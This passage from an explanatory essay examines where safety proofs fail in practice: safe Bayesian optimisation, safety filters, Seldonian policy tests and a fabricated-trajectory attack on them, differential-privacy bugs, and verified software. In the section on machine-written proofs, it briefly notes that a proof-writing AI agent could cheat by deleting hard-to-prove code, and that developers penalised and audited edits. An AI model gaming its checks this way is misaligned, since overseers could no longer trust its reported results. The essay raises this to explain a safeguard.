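In practice, programmers have set β to a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, write that to the best of their knowledge every earlier implementation used a heuristic like this, so "all theoretical safety guarantees are lost". They suggest that programmers used heuristics because one proved value of β had very large constants and a better one was hard to evaluate.

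Several projects reported good results with a guessed β. But an engineer cannot first tune β on the real system, because a trial with a bad β may be unsafe. If a few crashes are acceptable, other algorithms are more suitable than SafeOpt.

Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect of the guess on 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For each function, they drew the band with β = 2 for 10,000 sets of noisy measurements. On average, the function left the band at one or more points in 27% of cases. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, so the heuristic was far worse for some functions than for others. The formula gives a β of at least 10 for these functions, so the heuristic band is at most a fifth as wide as the proved one.

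They then ran several versions of the algorithm 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, again with a norm of 10. In the table, 0% performance is the safety threshold and 100% is the true optimum.

| Version | Runs with an unsafe trial (average) | Same, for the worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm set to 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
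| Norm set to 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm set to 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz-only method | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The worst function had unsafe trials in 2,862 of 10,000 runs with β = 2, and in 1,338 with the norm set too low. The runs with a norm setting used δ = 1%, so the second figure is 13 times the permitted failure rate. The theorem covers each function separately, and an engineer has only one function to tune, so the average failure rate of 0.859% across functions does not show that the target was met.

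Choosing a very high norm avoids violations but can prevent the search from starting. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the kernel is 1 for a setting paired with itself. After one measurement, σ at the measured setting is about 0.1. With δ at 1%, R at 0.01 and the norm set to 10, β is about 10.4, so the lower edge of the band is about 1.04 below the estimate. With the norm set to 20, it is about 2.0 below. The first setting must beat the threshold by at least that much before any neighbouring setting can count as safe. With β = 2, a margin of 0.2 is enough.

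An engineer also has no way of knowing which norm would be cautious, because a norm of 20 might be excessive for one function and too low for another. The kernel can be wrong as well. Fiedler and colleagues saw violations even with the correct norm when the kernel's length scale, which sets how quickly its value falls with distance, was four times too long.

### Safety from a Lipschitz bound alone

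Their alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), keeps the Gaussian process but uses it only to choose among settings already classed as safe. A new setting x′ becomes safe if

y − E − L × |x − x′| ≥ h,

where y is the measured performance at x and E is the largest possible measurement error. The true performance at x is at least y − E, and the performance at x′ can be lower than that by at most L × |x − x′|. The guarantee is therefore certain if L and E are correct, and a bad β can only slow the search. The engineer is free to adjust β at any time, even in the middle of a run.

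LoSBO had no violations in the experiments and found better settings than the version of SafeOpt with the correct norm. However, the researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10%, and they drew the noise from a range with known limits. The theorem predicts no violations under those conditions, and the experiments don't show what would happen if an engineer guessed L.

If the engineer's value for L is too low, LoSBO can approve unsafe settings. Suppose the threshold h is 1, the noise limit E is 0.1, a measurement gives 1.5 and the engineer believes that L is 2. LoSBO then approves settings up to 0.2 away. If L is really 4, performance at that distance could be as low as 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6, which is below the threshold. The noise limit can also fail, because noise that follows the usual bell curve has no maximum.

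The Lipschitz constant L has a plain meaning, the steepest possible slope of f. Fiedler and colleagues suggest that engineers could derive it from physics or accurate simulations. They rule out estimating it from trials on the real system, because those trials would already have to be safe. Measurements at a limited number of settings also could not confirm the bound. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object that both L and the noise limit are unknown in practice, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm.

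They also give an example in which smoothness breaks down exactly where safety ends. At every time step, a system's deviation from its target is multiplied by a, the setting to be tuned. With a = 0.9999 the deviation dies out, shrinking from 1 to about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. With a = 1.0001 it grows without limit, from 1 to about 22,000 over the same number of steps. If performance depends on this deviation, a valid L for the whole range is at least 110 million, and LoSBO could hardly leave its starting point. An L based on the well-behaved settings would be far too small at the edge of the safe region.

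### Estimating the norm from trials

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm but estimate it during the search. After each trial, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements to within the noise. It calculates the norm of each and takes one of the highest values. A neural network trained on artificial functions supplies a second estimate, and the algorithm uses the larger of the two. It does the same for small regions around each setting it has tried, because a function may be smooth there even if it is rough elsewhere.

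The resulting guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's. At the settings used in the experiments, the estimate is at least as large as the true norm with probability 90%, and this claim itself holds with 99% confidence. The band adds a 1% chance of error, so the probability that every trial is safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%. SafeOpt with the same δ guarantees 99%, but only if the user knows an upper bound on the norm.

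In tests, the algorithm did better than these figures. The estimate was too low for two of 200 random functions. In six simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft in wind, the algorithm improved the policy without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt often violated the threshold when given a low norm, and mostly explored little or stopped early when given a high one. The researchers also tuned the balancing controller of a real pendulum, and all 30 trials were safe.

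The proof assumes that the norm of the real function f and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution that real functions come from, and that the random functions in effect impose a prior belief about f. The 200 test functions were random sums of kernel functions, much like the ones the algorithm generates, so they came close to satisfying the assumption. The pendulum test is better evidence, but it used only one device and one starting point.

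An earlier version, *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), assumed instead that the average norm of the random functions is at least the true norm. The 2025 estimate is tighter. In both versions, the engineer no longer has to guess a number but has to trust that the real system resembles a collection of artificial functions.

### Filters that override unsafe actions

SafeOpt chooses a few settings and then measures how the system performs. A robot also needs protection while it moves, when its policy may choose many actions per second. A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces any that could lead to a situation where harm is unavoidable. The policy behind the filter can then be any learning program, even one that proposes unsafe actions.

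Filters differ in how they decide which actions to replace. A shield uses a finite model of the world, such as a grid of positions and a table of possible moves, to work out in advance which moves could lead to a position with no safe way out. Other filters work with continuous quantities such as position and speed. Some simulate the next few seconds before allowing an action. Others use a control barrier function, which is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. They allow only actions that keep this function from falling too quickly, so the system slows down as it nears the edge.

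A robot driving towards a wall can use its distance from the wall, d metres, as the barrier function. The filter limits its speed to d metres per second. A robot that starts 1 metre away and drives at the limit is 0.37 metres away after one second and 0.14 metres away after two. In theory it never reaches the wall, because the speed limit approaches zero as the distance does.

This calculation assumes that the robot moves at exactly the speed that the filter allows. If a slight slope adds 0.1 metres per second, the distance after t seconds is

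d = 1.1 × e^(−t) − 0.1,

which reaches zero after 2.4 seconds. The filter has applied its rule correctly throughout, but the robot has still hit the wall. An engineer who expects the slope can lower the speed limit by 0.1, which makes the robot back away when it comes within 0.1 metres. The proof then covers any push of up to 0.1 metres per second, and a stronger one will break it. A shield has the same weakness if the real robot can make a move that is missing from the table.

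*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a general theorem about learning with a safety filter. It starts from the largest set of states in which some choice of actions can avoid failure forever, under any disturbance the model allows. A perfect filter replaces an action only if that action might take the system out of this set, and always substitutes one that cannot. The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every training run starts inside the set, and that the dynamics do not change over time.

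Under these assumptions, the system never leaves the safe set, whichever learning algorithm proposes the actions. It starts in the set, and at every step the filter allows only actions that keep it there. The safety of learning therefore follows almost directly from the definition, but building the filter requires a correct model.

Oh and colleagues show that the best policy learned behind a perfect filter does as well in the long run as the best policy that is always safe. Many researchers had believed that a filter must limit what a program can learn. The result is a strong reason to use a good filter, but it does not make one easier to obtain.

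In their experiments, a simulated car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or a wall, or drive quickly around a circle inside a wall. The standard method for calculating the safe set does not scale beyond about six continuous dimensions, and the car had more than 40 observed quantities, so they trained neural networks to approximate the filter.

One filter used a network to classify the current state as safe or unsafe. Because the network was only approximately correct, some violations still occurred, but fewer than with two learning methods that had no filter. One of those methods, constrained policy optimisation, limits violations only on average, so it permits rare failures by design.

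A second filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a known safe state. It had no violations in five training runs per task. Oh and colleagues could prove this filter valid because a stationary car is safe in these tasks, but the proof requires the car to move as the simulation predicts. A simulated car can match the prediction exactly, but for a real car the simulation would also have to model the tyres, brakes and road accurately.

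A program can instead learn the dynamics from data. Many such methods model the unknown part of the dynamics with a Gaussian process and allow for the uncertainty in its predictions. Oh and colleagues note that these methods generally need a rough initial model, a starting region known to be safe and a backup controller, and that their guarantees hold only with high probability. That probability again depends on a valid error band. If the band has the form μ ± βσ, proving that it is valid may require a norm bound for the unknown dynamics, which is no easier to find than one for f.

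### Approving a policy from past records

When people already have a working policy, they can test a proposed replacement on past records before using it. This approach needs trustworthy data but no smoothness bound or model of the dynamics.

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) set out a general framework for such tests and named the algorithms "Seldonian", after Isaac Asimov's character Hari Seldon. The user defines acceptable behaviour and sets a permitted chance of failure, δ. The algorithm must return an acceptable result with probability at least 1 − δ. In an earlier application to digital marketing, the user chose a minimum expected reward for the policy.

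*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the framework to language models. Its algorithm chooses a candidate using one part of the data and tests it on the other, because a candidate tends to look good on the data used to select it. If the algorithm cannot confirm that the candidate is safe, it returns "No Solution Found", which counts as a safe outcome.

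*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that conformal methods limit the expected loss, whereas a Seldonian test limits the probability of returning an unacceptable policy. Conformal methods can also constrain a policy that somebody else trained, while a Seldonian algorithm certifies only the solution it returns.

In reinforcement learning, the usual requirement is that the new policy perform at least as well as the old one. The records are trajectories, each listing the states, actions and rewards in one episode, such as a patient's course of treatment. A trajectory's return is its total reward, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1.

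Since the records come from the old policy, the test has to estimate what the new one would have achieved. To do this, importance sampling weights each trajectory by how much more likely it is under the new policy. If the new policy is twice as likely to choose a recorded action, that action contributes a factor of 2. The factors multiply, so 20 such actions in a row give a weight of about a million.

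The test averages the weighted returns of n trajectories and subtracts a margin for chance:

lower bound = average − b × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where b is the largest value that a weighted return can have. It approves the new policy if the lower bound is at least the old policy's expected return. The formula works for any distribution of returns. It does assume that the trajectories are independent, and that they are genuine records from the environment in which the new policy will run.

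Large weights make b, and therefore the margin, very large. Many users prefer weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of all the weights. This keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, so b can be 1 and the test needs much less data. But dividing by a common sum makes the terms depend on one another. The proof of the formula requires independent terms, so, as with SafeOpt's β, the theorem does not cover the version that works better in practice.

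### One false record in 1,500

Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, asked how many fabricated trajectories an attacker would have to add to get a bad policy approved. They used a small grid world and a type 1 diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. In the simulator, a policy sets the parameters that determine how much insulin a patient injects before a meal. The new policy had a lower expected return than the old one in both the grid world (0.728 against 0.797) and the diabetes simulator (0.145 against 0.218).

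The best attack adds copies of an invented trajectory that has the largest possible weight and a perfect return of 1. Adding one such trajectory to 1,500 genuine ones was enough to defeat the test when it used weighted importance sampling. When the test used ordinary importance sampling, it took 49, or 3.2% of the enlarged dataset. These numbers were the same for both tasks. Adding that many raised the chance that the test approved the bad policy from about 0% to about 100%.

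A single false trajectory can dominate the weighted average. If the genuine weights add up to 1,500 and the false trajectory has a weight of one million, it carries 99.85% of the total weight, so the average is close to 1 whatever the genuine records contain. With δ at 5%, the margin is about 0.03, so the lower bound is about 0.97, far above the old policy's return in either task.

For ordinary importance sampling, each false trajectory contributes the maximum value b. If b is very large, k copies raise the average by about b × k/(n + k), while the margin is b × √(ln(1/δ)/(2(n + k))). The attack succeeds once the increase exceeds the margin. With n = 1,500 and δ = 5%, this first happens at k = 49, where k/(n + k) is 0.0316 and the square root is 0.0311. The count was the same in both tasks because b cancels out.

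The higher count does not make ordinary importance sampling the better choice. When b is large, its margin on clean data is so wide that the test would reject almost any new policy, even a much better one. Ozisik and Thomas also warn against concluding that it is less sensitive. Weighted importance sampling gives a more accurate estimate, so its lower bound starts out closer to the approval threshold.

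Ozisik and Thomas chose the worst possible false data, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of ordinary errors, which would rarely all favour the new policy so strongly. But errors in medical records can be serious. An earlier project trained a treatment policy for sepsis on data that came partly from doctors' handwritten notes. Ozisik and Thomas suggest that 49 trajectories could correspond to a morning's data from a wrongly configured insulin pump. Deleting strange-looking records is not a general solution, because rare but genuine events may look just as strange.

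### Capping the weights

Their repair, Panacea, caps the weights. The user supplies an upper limit k on the number of corrupt trajectories and a limit α on how far those trajectories may raise the lower bound. A formula then gives the cap. For ordinary importance sampling with 1,500 trajectories, k = 49, α = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the cap is about 3.1, and Panacea reduces any larger weight to that value.

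With α = 0.1, no attack of up to about 150 trajectories defeated ordinary importance sampling in either task. Panacea's protection shrank as α grew. At α = 0.5 the attack needed 59 trajectories for diabetes and 68 for the grid world, and at α = 5 it needed 49 and 50, almost the same as without Panacea.

For weighted importance sampling in the diabetes task, the number of trajectories needed rose from 1 to 65 at α = 0.01 and at α = 0.5, but stayed at 1 at α = 1. The improvement is less useful than it looks because, for α up to 0.5, the formula sets the cap no higher than the smallest weight, so every trajectory ends up with the same weight. The estimate is then the average return in the records, which gives no information about the new policy. On clean data, that average minus the margin will almost always be below the old policy's expected return, so the test will reject better policies along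 with worse ones.

Panacea also needs a correct k. Ozisik and Thomas set k to the actual number of false trajectories, which a real user would not know. They suggest estimating k from the known error rates of the software that processes the data. Panacea replaces the assumption that no records are corrupt with the assumption that at most k are. This is an improvement where a hospital has audited its records, but the guarantee no longer holds if k is too low.

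### When the environment changes

Even accurate records describe only the environment they came from. If patients begin taking a new drug, the Seldonian test still estimates how the new policy would have performed before they took it. As with conformal prediction, more data from before the change would not correct this.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) addresses part of this problem. Developers often retrain a policy when its environment changes, but retraining can erase safe behaviour learned earlier. SafeAdapt preserves that behaviour for the original task. The user supplies a function that labels an action in a given state as unsafe if it could lead directly to an unsafe state. The algorithm then finds a region of network parameters in which every policy chooses a safe action wherever an unsafe one is available. If a retraining step takes the parameters outside this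 region, the algorithm moves them back.

In two kinds of grid world, this kept the retrained policies safe on the original task while they learned a new one. Policies retrained with a common method that only discourages large changes to important parameters could forget how to avoid hazards.

SafeAdapt does not need a full model of the dynamics, but its labels contain some of the same knowledge because they depend on where each action can lead. The labels also describe only the original environment. In Frozen Lake, one of the test tasks, the agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes in the ice. If the holes move, the retrained policy is still provably safe on the old map, but the certificate does not cover the new one.

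## The analysed algorithm and the program that runs

Most of the theorems so far concern algorithms as described on paper. The programs people run may contain coding errors, and they depend on compilers, libraries, operating systems and chips. The trusted base is everything that a proof does not cover but that must be correct for the proof to apply. Rounding can make a program depart from the analysed algorithm, but an ordinary bug can make it depart much further.

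### A privacy guarantee with too little noise

Differential privacy is a guarantee that a trained model reveals little about any one record in its training data. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set E of possible results,

P(result from D is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in E) + δ.

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much adding or removing one record can change the probability of a result. If ε is 0.21, the result can become at most 1.23 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ. If ε is 2.79, it can become up to about 16 times as likely.

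The standard training method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of training examples and compute each one's gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to adjust the network to do better on that example.
2. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C.
3. Add up the gradients, then add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to C.
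4. Adjust the network using the noisy total.

One example can change the total by at most C, so adding enough noise hides whether the example was included. The proof derives ε from the ratio of the noise to C, and the program has to use the same ratio.

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) examined a program for a variant called Backpropagation Clipping. The program trained a network to read handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy and a claimed ε of 0.21, which seemed to be a 30-fold improvement on the state of the art.

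The researchers trained 100,000 networks on the MNIST digits and another 100,000 on the same digits plus one mislabelled image. They then guessed that a network had seen the extra image if its error on that image was below a threshold. They guessed this for 4,922 of the networks that had seen the image and 174 that had not. Even after a generous allowance for chance, the first rate was at least 16 times the second. An ε of 0.21 permits a ratio of only about 1.23, so the true ε had to be above 2.79. The probability that chance alone explained the result was below one in ten billion.

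The problem arose because the program averaged the error over a batch of 4,096 images, which divided each image's contribution by 4,096 before clipping limited it to a fixed maximum size. The code set the noise as if the division came after clipping, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began correcting the program. With the right amount of noise, the network was significantly less accurate.

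Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier privacy programs with very similar mistakes. They also point out that a quick check would have exposed this one. If every example's gradient were within the claimed limit, the total gradient could not be longer than the batch size times that limit, but in this program it was.

This kind of test, called a privacy audit, gives a lower bound on ε, while the proof gives an upper bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, the proof or the code contains an error. An audit that finds no violation does not confirm the guarantee, because another image or a better guessing rule might have revealed one.

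In an audit by repeated training, a thousand networks would have been enough to reject the claimed ε with 99% confidence. Training that many takes about eight hours on one graphics processor for digit recognition but is infeasible for a large language model. Researchers have therefore developed audits that need only one training run, in which a guesser tries to work out which of many known examples the training used. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) examines the limits of these audits. Earlier experiments had suggested that for some algorithms the lower bound from a single run stays below the true ε however many examples the auditor uses, so the audit could miss a modest bug.

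*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) points out that most audits look only at a program's inputs and outputs, and that modern private algorithms are hard to audit this way because they chain together many different components. It proposes a "grey-box" audit that also uses some information about the program's internals, so that developers can use it like a debugger.

### Shuffled data and a proof about random sampling

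Some mismatches between proof and program are deliberate. The usual privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, in which each example enters each batch independently with a small fixed probability. This sampling produces batches of varying size, which are awkward for the hardware, and requires the program to fetch examples from all over the dataset. Most programs instead shuffle the dataset and cut it into equal batches. Martín Abadi and colleagues, who introduced DP-SGD in 2016, wrote that they shuffled in practice and assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis".

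*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much this matters. Under Poisson sampling, an observer doesn't know whether a given example was in any batch, whereas shuffling puts it in exactly one batch per pass through the data, and the results from the other batches can help to show which one. With a noise level of 0.5, 10,000 steps and δ at one in a million, ε is below 1.96 for Poisson sampling and above 10.99 for shuffling. This raises the permitted ratio of probabilities from about 7 to about 60,000. In this case, shuffling gives almost no more protection than taking the examples in a fixed order. With a noise level of 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

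These figures describe the worst case, in which an observer sees the noisy total at every step and the dataset is chosen to make the leak as large as possible. Someone who sees only the finished model may learn much less. But a differential privacy guarantee must hold in the worst case, so a developer who shuffles the data and reports an ε of 1.96 is claiming a guarantee that the program does not have.

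This practice has continued. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) notes that programmers rarely implement Poisson sampling and that nobody seemed to have used it to train with DP-SGD on a massive dataset. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) found that leading programs shuffled their data but reported the privacy figure calculated for Poisson sampling. According to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), many large-scale programs still use shuffling because it is more efficient.

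### Bugs around verified code

The proofs for the privacy programs covered only their algorithms. Formally verified software has a machine-checked proof about the program itself, which should rule out mistakes like the misplaced division.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, using protocols that are notoriously hard to program. The researchers found 16 bugs, of which eleven were in the shim layer (the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk), three were in the verification tools and two were in the specifications. They found none in the verified protocols, whereas well-established unverified systems have had many protocol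 bugs.

The shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the operating system, the disk and the network. Verdi's code treated the result of one call to the operating system as a client's whole request, and the server crashed if only part of the request had arrived. When saving its data, Verdi also erased the old copy before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost both. Chapar's algorithms required a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A single lost message could prevent a server's users from ever seeing an update.

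Two of the tool bugs could make IronFleet's verifier approve incorrect programs. One of the specification bugs was that IronFleet's specification did not require protection against carrying out the same request twice. The researchers changed seven lines of code to disable this protection, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification did not require it.

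One of Verdi's crashes happened inside code generated from a verified function. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack, the memory a program uses for nested calls. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not cover how much memory the function would need.

Fonseca and colleagues did not look for bugs in the operating systems, the core of the verifiers or the hardware, so their study provides little evidence about those parts of the trusted base. The systems were also research prototypes. Still, nearly all the bugs were in the interface code, the tools or the specifications, even though the interface code was typically only a few hundred lines long in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems, and its shim layer had no known bugs.

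Compilers show the same pattern. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of tests with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong machine code for others. One of them was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source program does. Csmith found errors in CompCert's unverified parts but none in its verified core. On the middle end, the stage that optimises a program, the blog post *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the researchers' remark that in CompCert "the middle-end bugs we found in all other compilers are absent".

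In both studies the proofs held where they applied, and the failures came from parts they did not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a more recent case involving Lean, a programming language and proof checker. It describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression program zlib, which means running it on huge numbers of random or altered inputs to try to make it fail. The fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers can often exploit. The error was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on.

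A proof about a design gives less protection than any of these. Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses, has a formal specification, but most Raft programs have no proof that they follow it. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports bugs in such programs. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in finding bugs, but it also calls formal verification "a great starting point" and expects that Raft programs would have far more bugs without the specification.

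### A product announced as verified

Users usually hear that a product is "verified", but not under what conditions. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced that it and a partner had verified 62 RISC-V instructions in SP1 Hypercube, software that runs other programs and produces a short cryptographic proof that it ran them correctly. RISC-V is an open standard for computer processors. The theorems, written in the proof assistant Lean, were meant to show that SP1 carries out each instruction as the official RISC-V model requires.

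Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, counted complete and correct proofs for 51 of the 62 instructions. Three instructions had no theorem. The theorems for six others depended on unfinished steps, and four of these theorems also described the wrong operation. One theorem was vacuous because a copying mistake made it assume that the same number was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the proof. The instruction itself turned out to be correct.

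The remaining instruction, JALR, had a real bug. JALR makes a program jump to a calculated address. The standard requires the processor to set the last binary digit of that address to zero first, but SP1 skipped this step. The theorem assumed that the address was already divisible by four, which excluded every input for which the missing step would matter. SP1 crashed on such inputs, and a standard set of compatibility tests found the bug. An attacker might have used the crash to disrupt a service, but not to get a false result accepted.

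Succinct soon fixed the bug, and its announcement had listed several other assumptions. Lean's checker made no errors. Each problem was in what the theorems assumed or stated, or in the claim that all of them were finished.

### Machine-written proofs for existing libraries

Verification used to be too expensive for most software. The seL4 operating-system kernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October, describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude wrote proofs about 123 existing open-source libraries. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the process works:

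1. Take a library's fuzz harness, a short test program that developers already use to feed the library random inputs.
2. Compile the library and the harness into one RISC-V program, with extra checks that turn memory errors into crashes.
3. Combine this program with formal models of RISC-V and Linux to generate, automatically, the statement that it never crashes.
4. Have Claude write a proof, which the proof checker Rocq accepts or rejects.
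5. If Claude finds a genuine bug, have it correct the library, generate the statement again for the new program, and prove that.

An agent that is allowed to edit the program could cheat, for example by deleting the parts that are hard to prove. The developers therefore penalised edits, recorded them all and audited them.

The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to produce. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and lists a buffer overflow in the library libexpat among the bugs. People hardly need to read the proofs, because Rocq checks them.

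The theorems cover single-threaded, statically linked RISC-V programs, which run one sequence of instructions at a time and have all their library code in one file. They guarantee that the program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 MB, with no memory errors or failed checks, whatever the modelled operating system does. The developers can raise the input limit by generating and proving a new statement.

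Each theorem is also about one harness, which typically makes one fixed series of calls to its library. Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small invented library that reads data in pieces. Its harness opens a data source, reads once and closes it, which never fails. But if another program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte source and then asks for 40 more, the library wrongly compares the second request with the full 64 bytes instead of the 24 that remain, and reads 16 bytes past the end. The proof about the harness is correct, but it doesn't cover a program that reads twice.

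Lim and colleagues have published harnesses for 29 libraries that make every legal sequence of calls to the library. They present these as open challenges because the proofs would have to cover sequences of any length and all the state the library keeps between calls.

### Removing the compiler from the trusted base

A proof about source code normally assumes that the compiler is correct, and Yang and colleagues' results show why that is risky. *Trustworthy Verification of RISC-V Binaries Using Symbolic Execution in HolBA* (Palmskog, Lindner and colleagues, 2025) adds that such a proof may also assume the correctness of any assembly code (hand-written machine instructions) in the program. Developers can avoid relying on an unverified compiler by verifying it, as CompCert's developers did, or by proving the property for the machine code it produced. The machine-code proof will fail if the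 compiler has introduced an error that violates the property.

The second approach has been used before. *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021) reports that seL4's developers built the tools for 32-bit Arm processors and later extended their proof to 64-bit RISC-V machine code. The Anthropic and Theorem project also works on machine code, so its theorems do not depend on the compiler.

However, this holds only for the exact program that was verified. Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors, with dynamic linking and a different standard library, and normally without the extra memory checks. The proof does not cover these programs, which were compiled separately from the same source code. The proof is still good evidence that the source code is free of the errors it rules out, but to apply it to the program on a laptop, the user has to trust the compiler that produced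 that program.

The security companies Zellic and V12 are trying to close this gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete run of an x86 program that includes glibc, the standard library on most Linux systems. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. The work is harder than on RISC-V because glibc contains versions of its routines tuned for particular processors. The routine that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions in the version for the chosen processor, compared with 14 in the simpler RISC-V library.

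Its assumptions are correspondingly specific. The processor must match the one in the developers' test machine. A small piece of code that Linux adds to every program must be the version on that machine, or absent. The operating system must never refuse a request for memory, nothing outside the program may interfere with it, and the user must not have changed glibc's settings. The program must again be single-threaded and statically linked. The theorem also allows the program to crash before its main part begins. An administrator could check the processor model in seconds, but the memory assumption may well fail on a busy machine.

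Both projects trust a model of Linux. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) instead verified an operating system, a small Unix-like kernel called xv6 with 6,657 lines of code, and AI agents wrote the proofs. The theorem covers interrupts, power failures and eight processor cores working at once. It implies, for example, that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a list of error messages. It does not guarantee that the system will print anything, or that one program cannot learn another's data.

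The table shows what each project still trusts or assumes.

| Project | What the proof covers | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 RISC-V test programs | The harnesses and theorem statements; models of RISC-V and single-threaded Linux programs; Rocq and the computer it runs on |
| Zellic and V12 | Full runs of an x86 program with glibc | The theorem statement; models of x86 and Linux; the proof checker; the assumptions about processor, memory and interference |
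| Kaashoek and Zeldovich | The xv6 kernel and several small programs | The theorem statement; models of the processor, shared memory and devices; Rocq |

None of the three rows includes the compiler, but all of them include a model of the hardware, which can be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6, one in the official RISC-V model, and one in the tool that translates that model into Lean. The same RISC-V model is the standard for SP1's proofs. Real chips can also have faults that no model includes.

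### Testing what the proof trusts

Since proofs cannot cover the trusted base, developers have to test it. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools aimed mainly at the boundary between verified and unverified code. The tools duplicate and reorder network messages, interrupt disk operations and make system calls fail. They can detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

*Keel* (2026) reports a similar exercise for a verified program that checks proofs inside the Linux kernel. Its developers ran the program on about 64 million altered inputs to test whether the compiled C code behaved as the formal model predicted, though this could not strengthen the proof itself. The program never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The runs took two hours in total, so they support the model but do not rule out rarer discrepancies.

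Anthropic's project applied the same idea to a description of a programming language. According to OpenNET, it included a new interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal account of how Python behaves. The proof does not show that the account matches real Python, so the developers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the exceptions were known edge cases.

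None of the three machine-code projects extends to the graphics processors that run most large neural networks, where thousands of threads work at once. A proof that a program never crashes would also not have revealed the error in Backpropagation Clipping, because its training program ran to the end without reporting an error. To rule out the error by proof, the developers would have needed a theorem about the privacy of the program itself.

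## The property proved and the property needed

A proof is of little use if its specification does not describe what people need, even if the reasoning is correct, the assumptions are true and the code matches what the proof describes.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu et al., 2026) uses the example of a program that has to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the number 20 first appears at position 1, counting from zero. A specification is weak if every correct program meets it but some incorrect ones do too. For example, requiring only that 20 appear at the returned position would allow the program to return 3. A specification is vacuous if every program meets it. One that covers only lists where 20 appears twice and no entry repeats is vacuous, because no such list exists. A specification is misdirected if a correct program can fail it and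 an incorrect one can meet it, as when it requires the last position instead of the first.

A specification can also be too strict. If it does not allow the answer "not found", a correct program will fail verification, and somebody will probably investigate. With a weak or vacuous specification, the proof succeeds, so there is no failure to prompt an investigation.

### Collision avoidance, one advisory at a time

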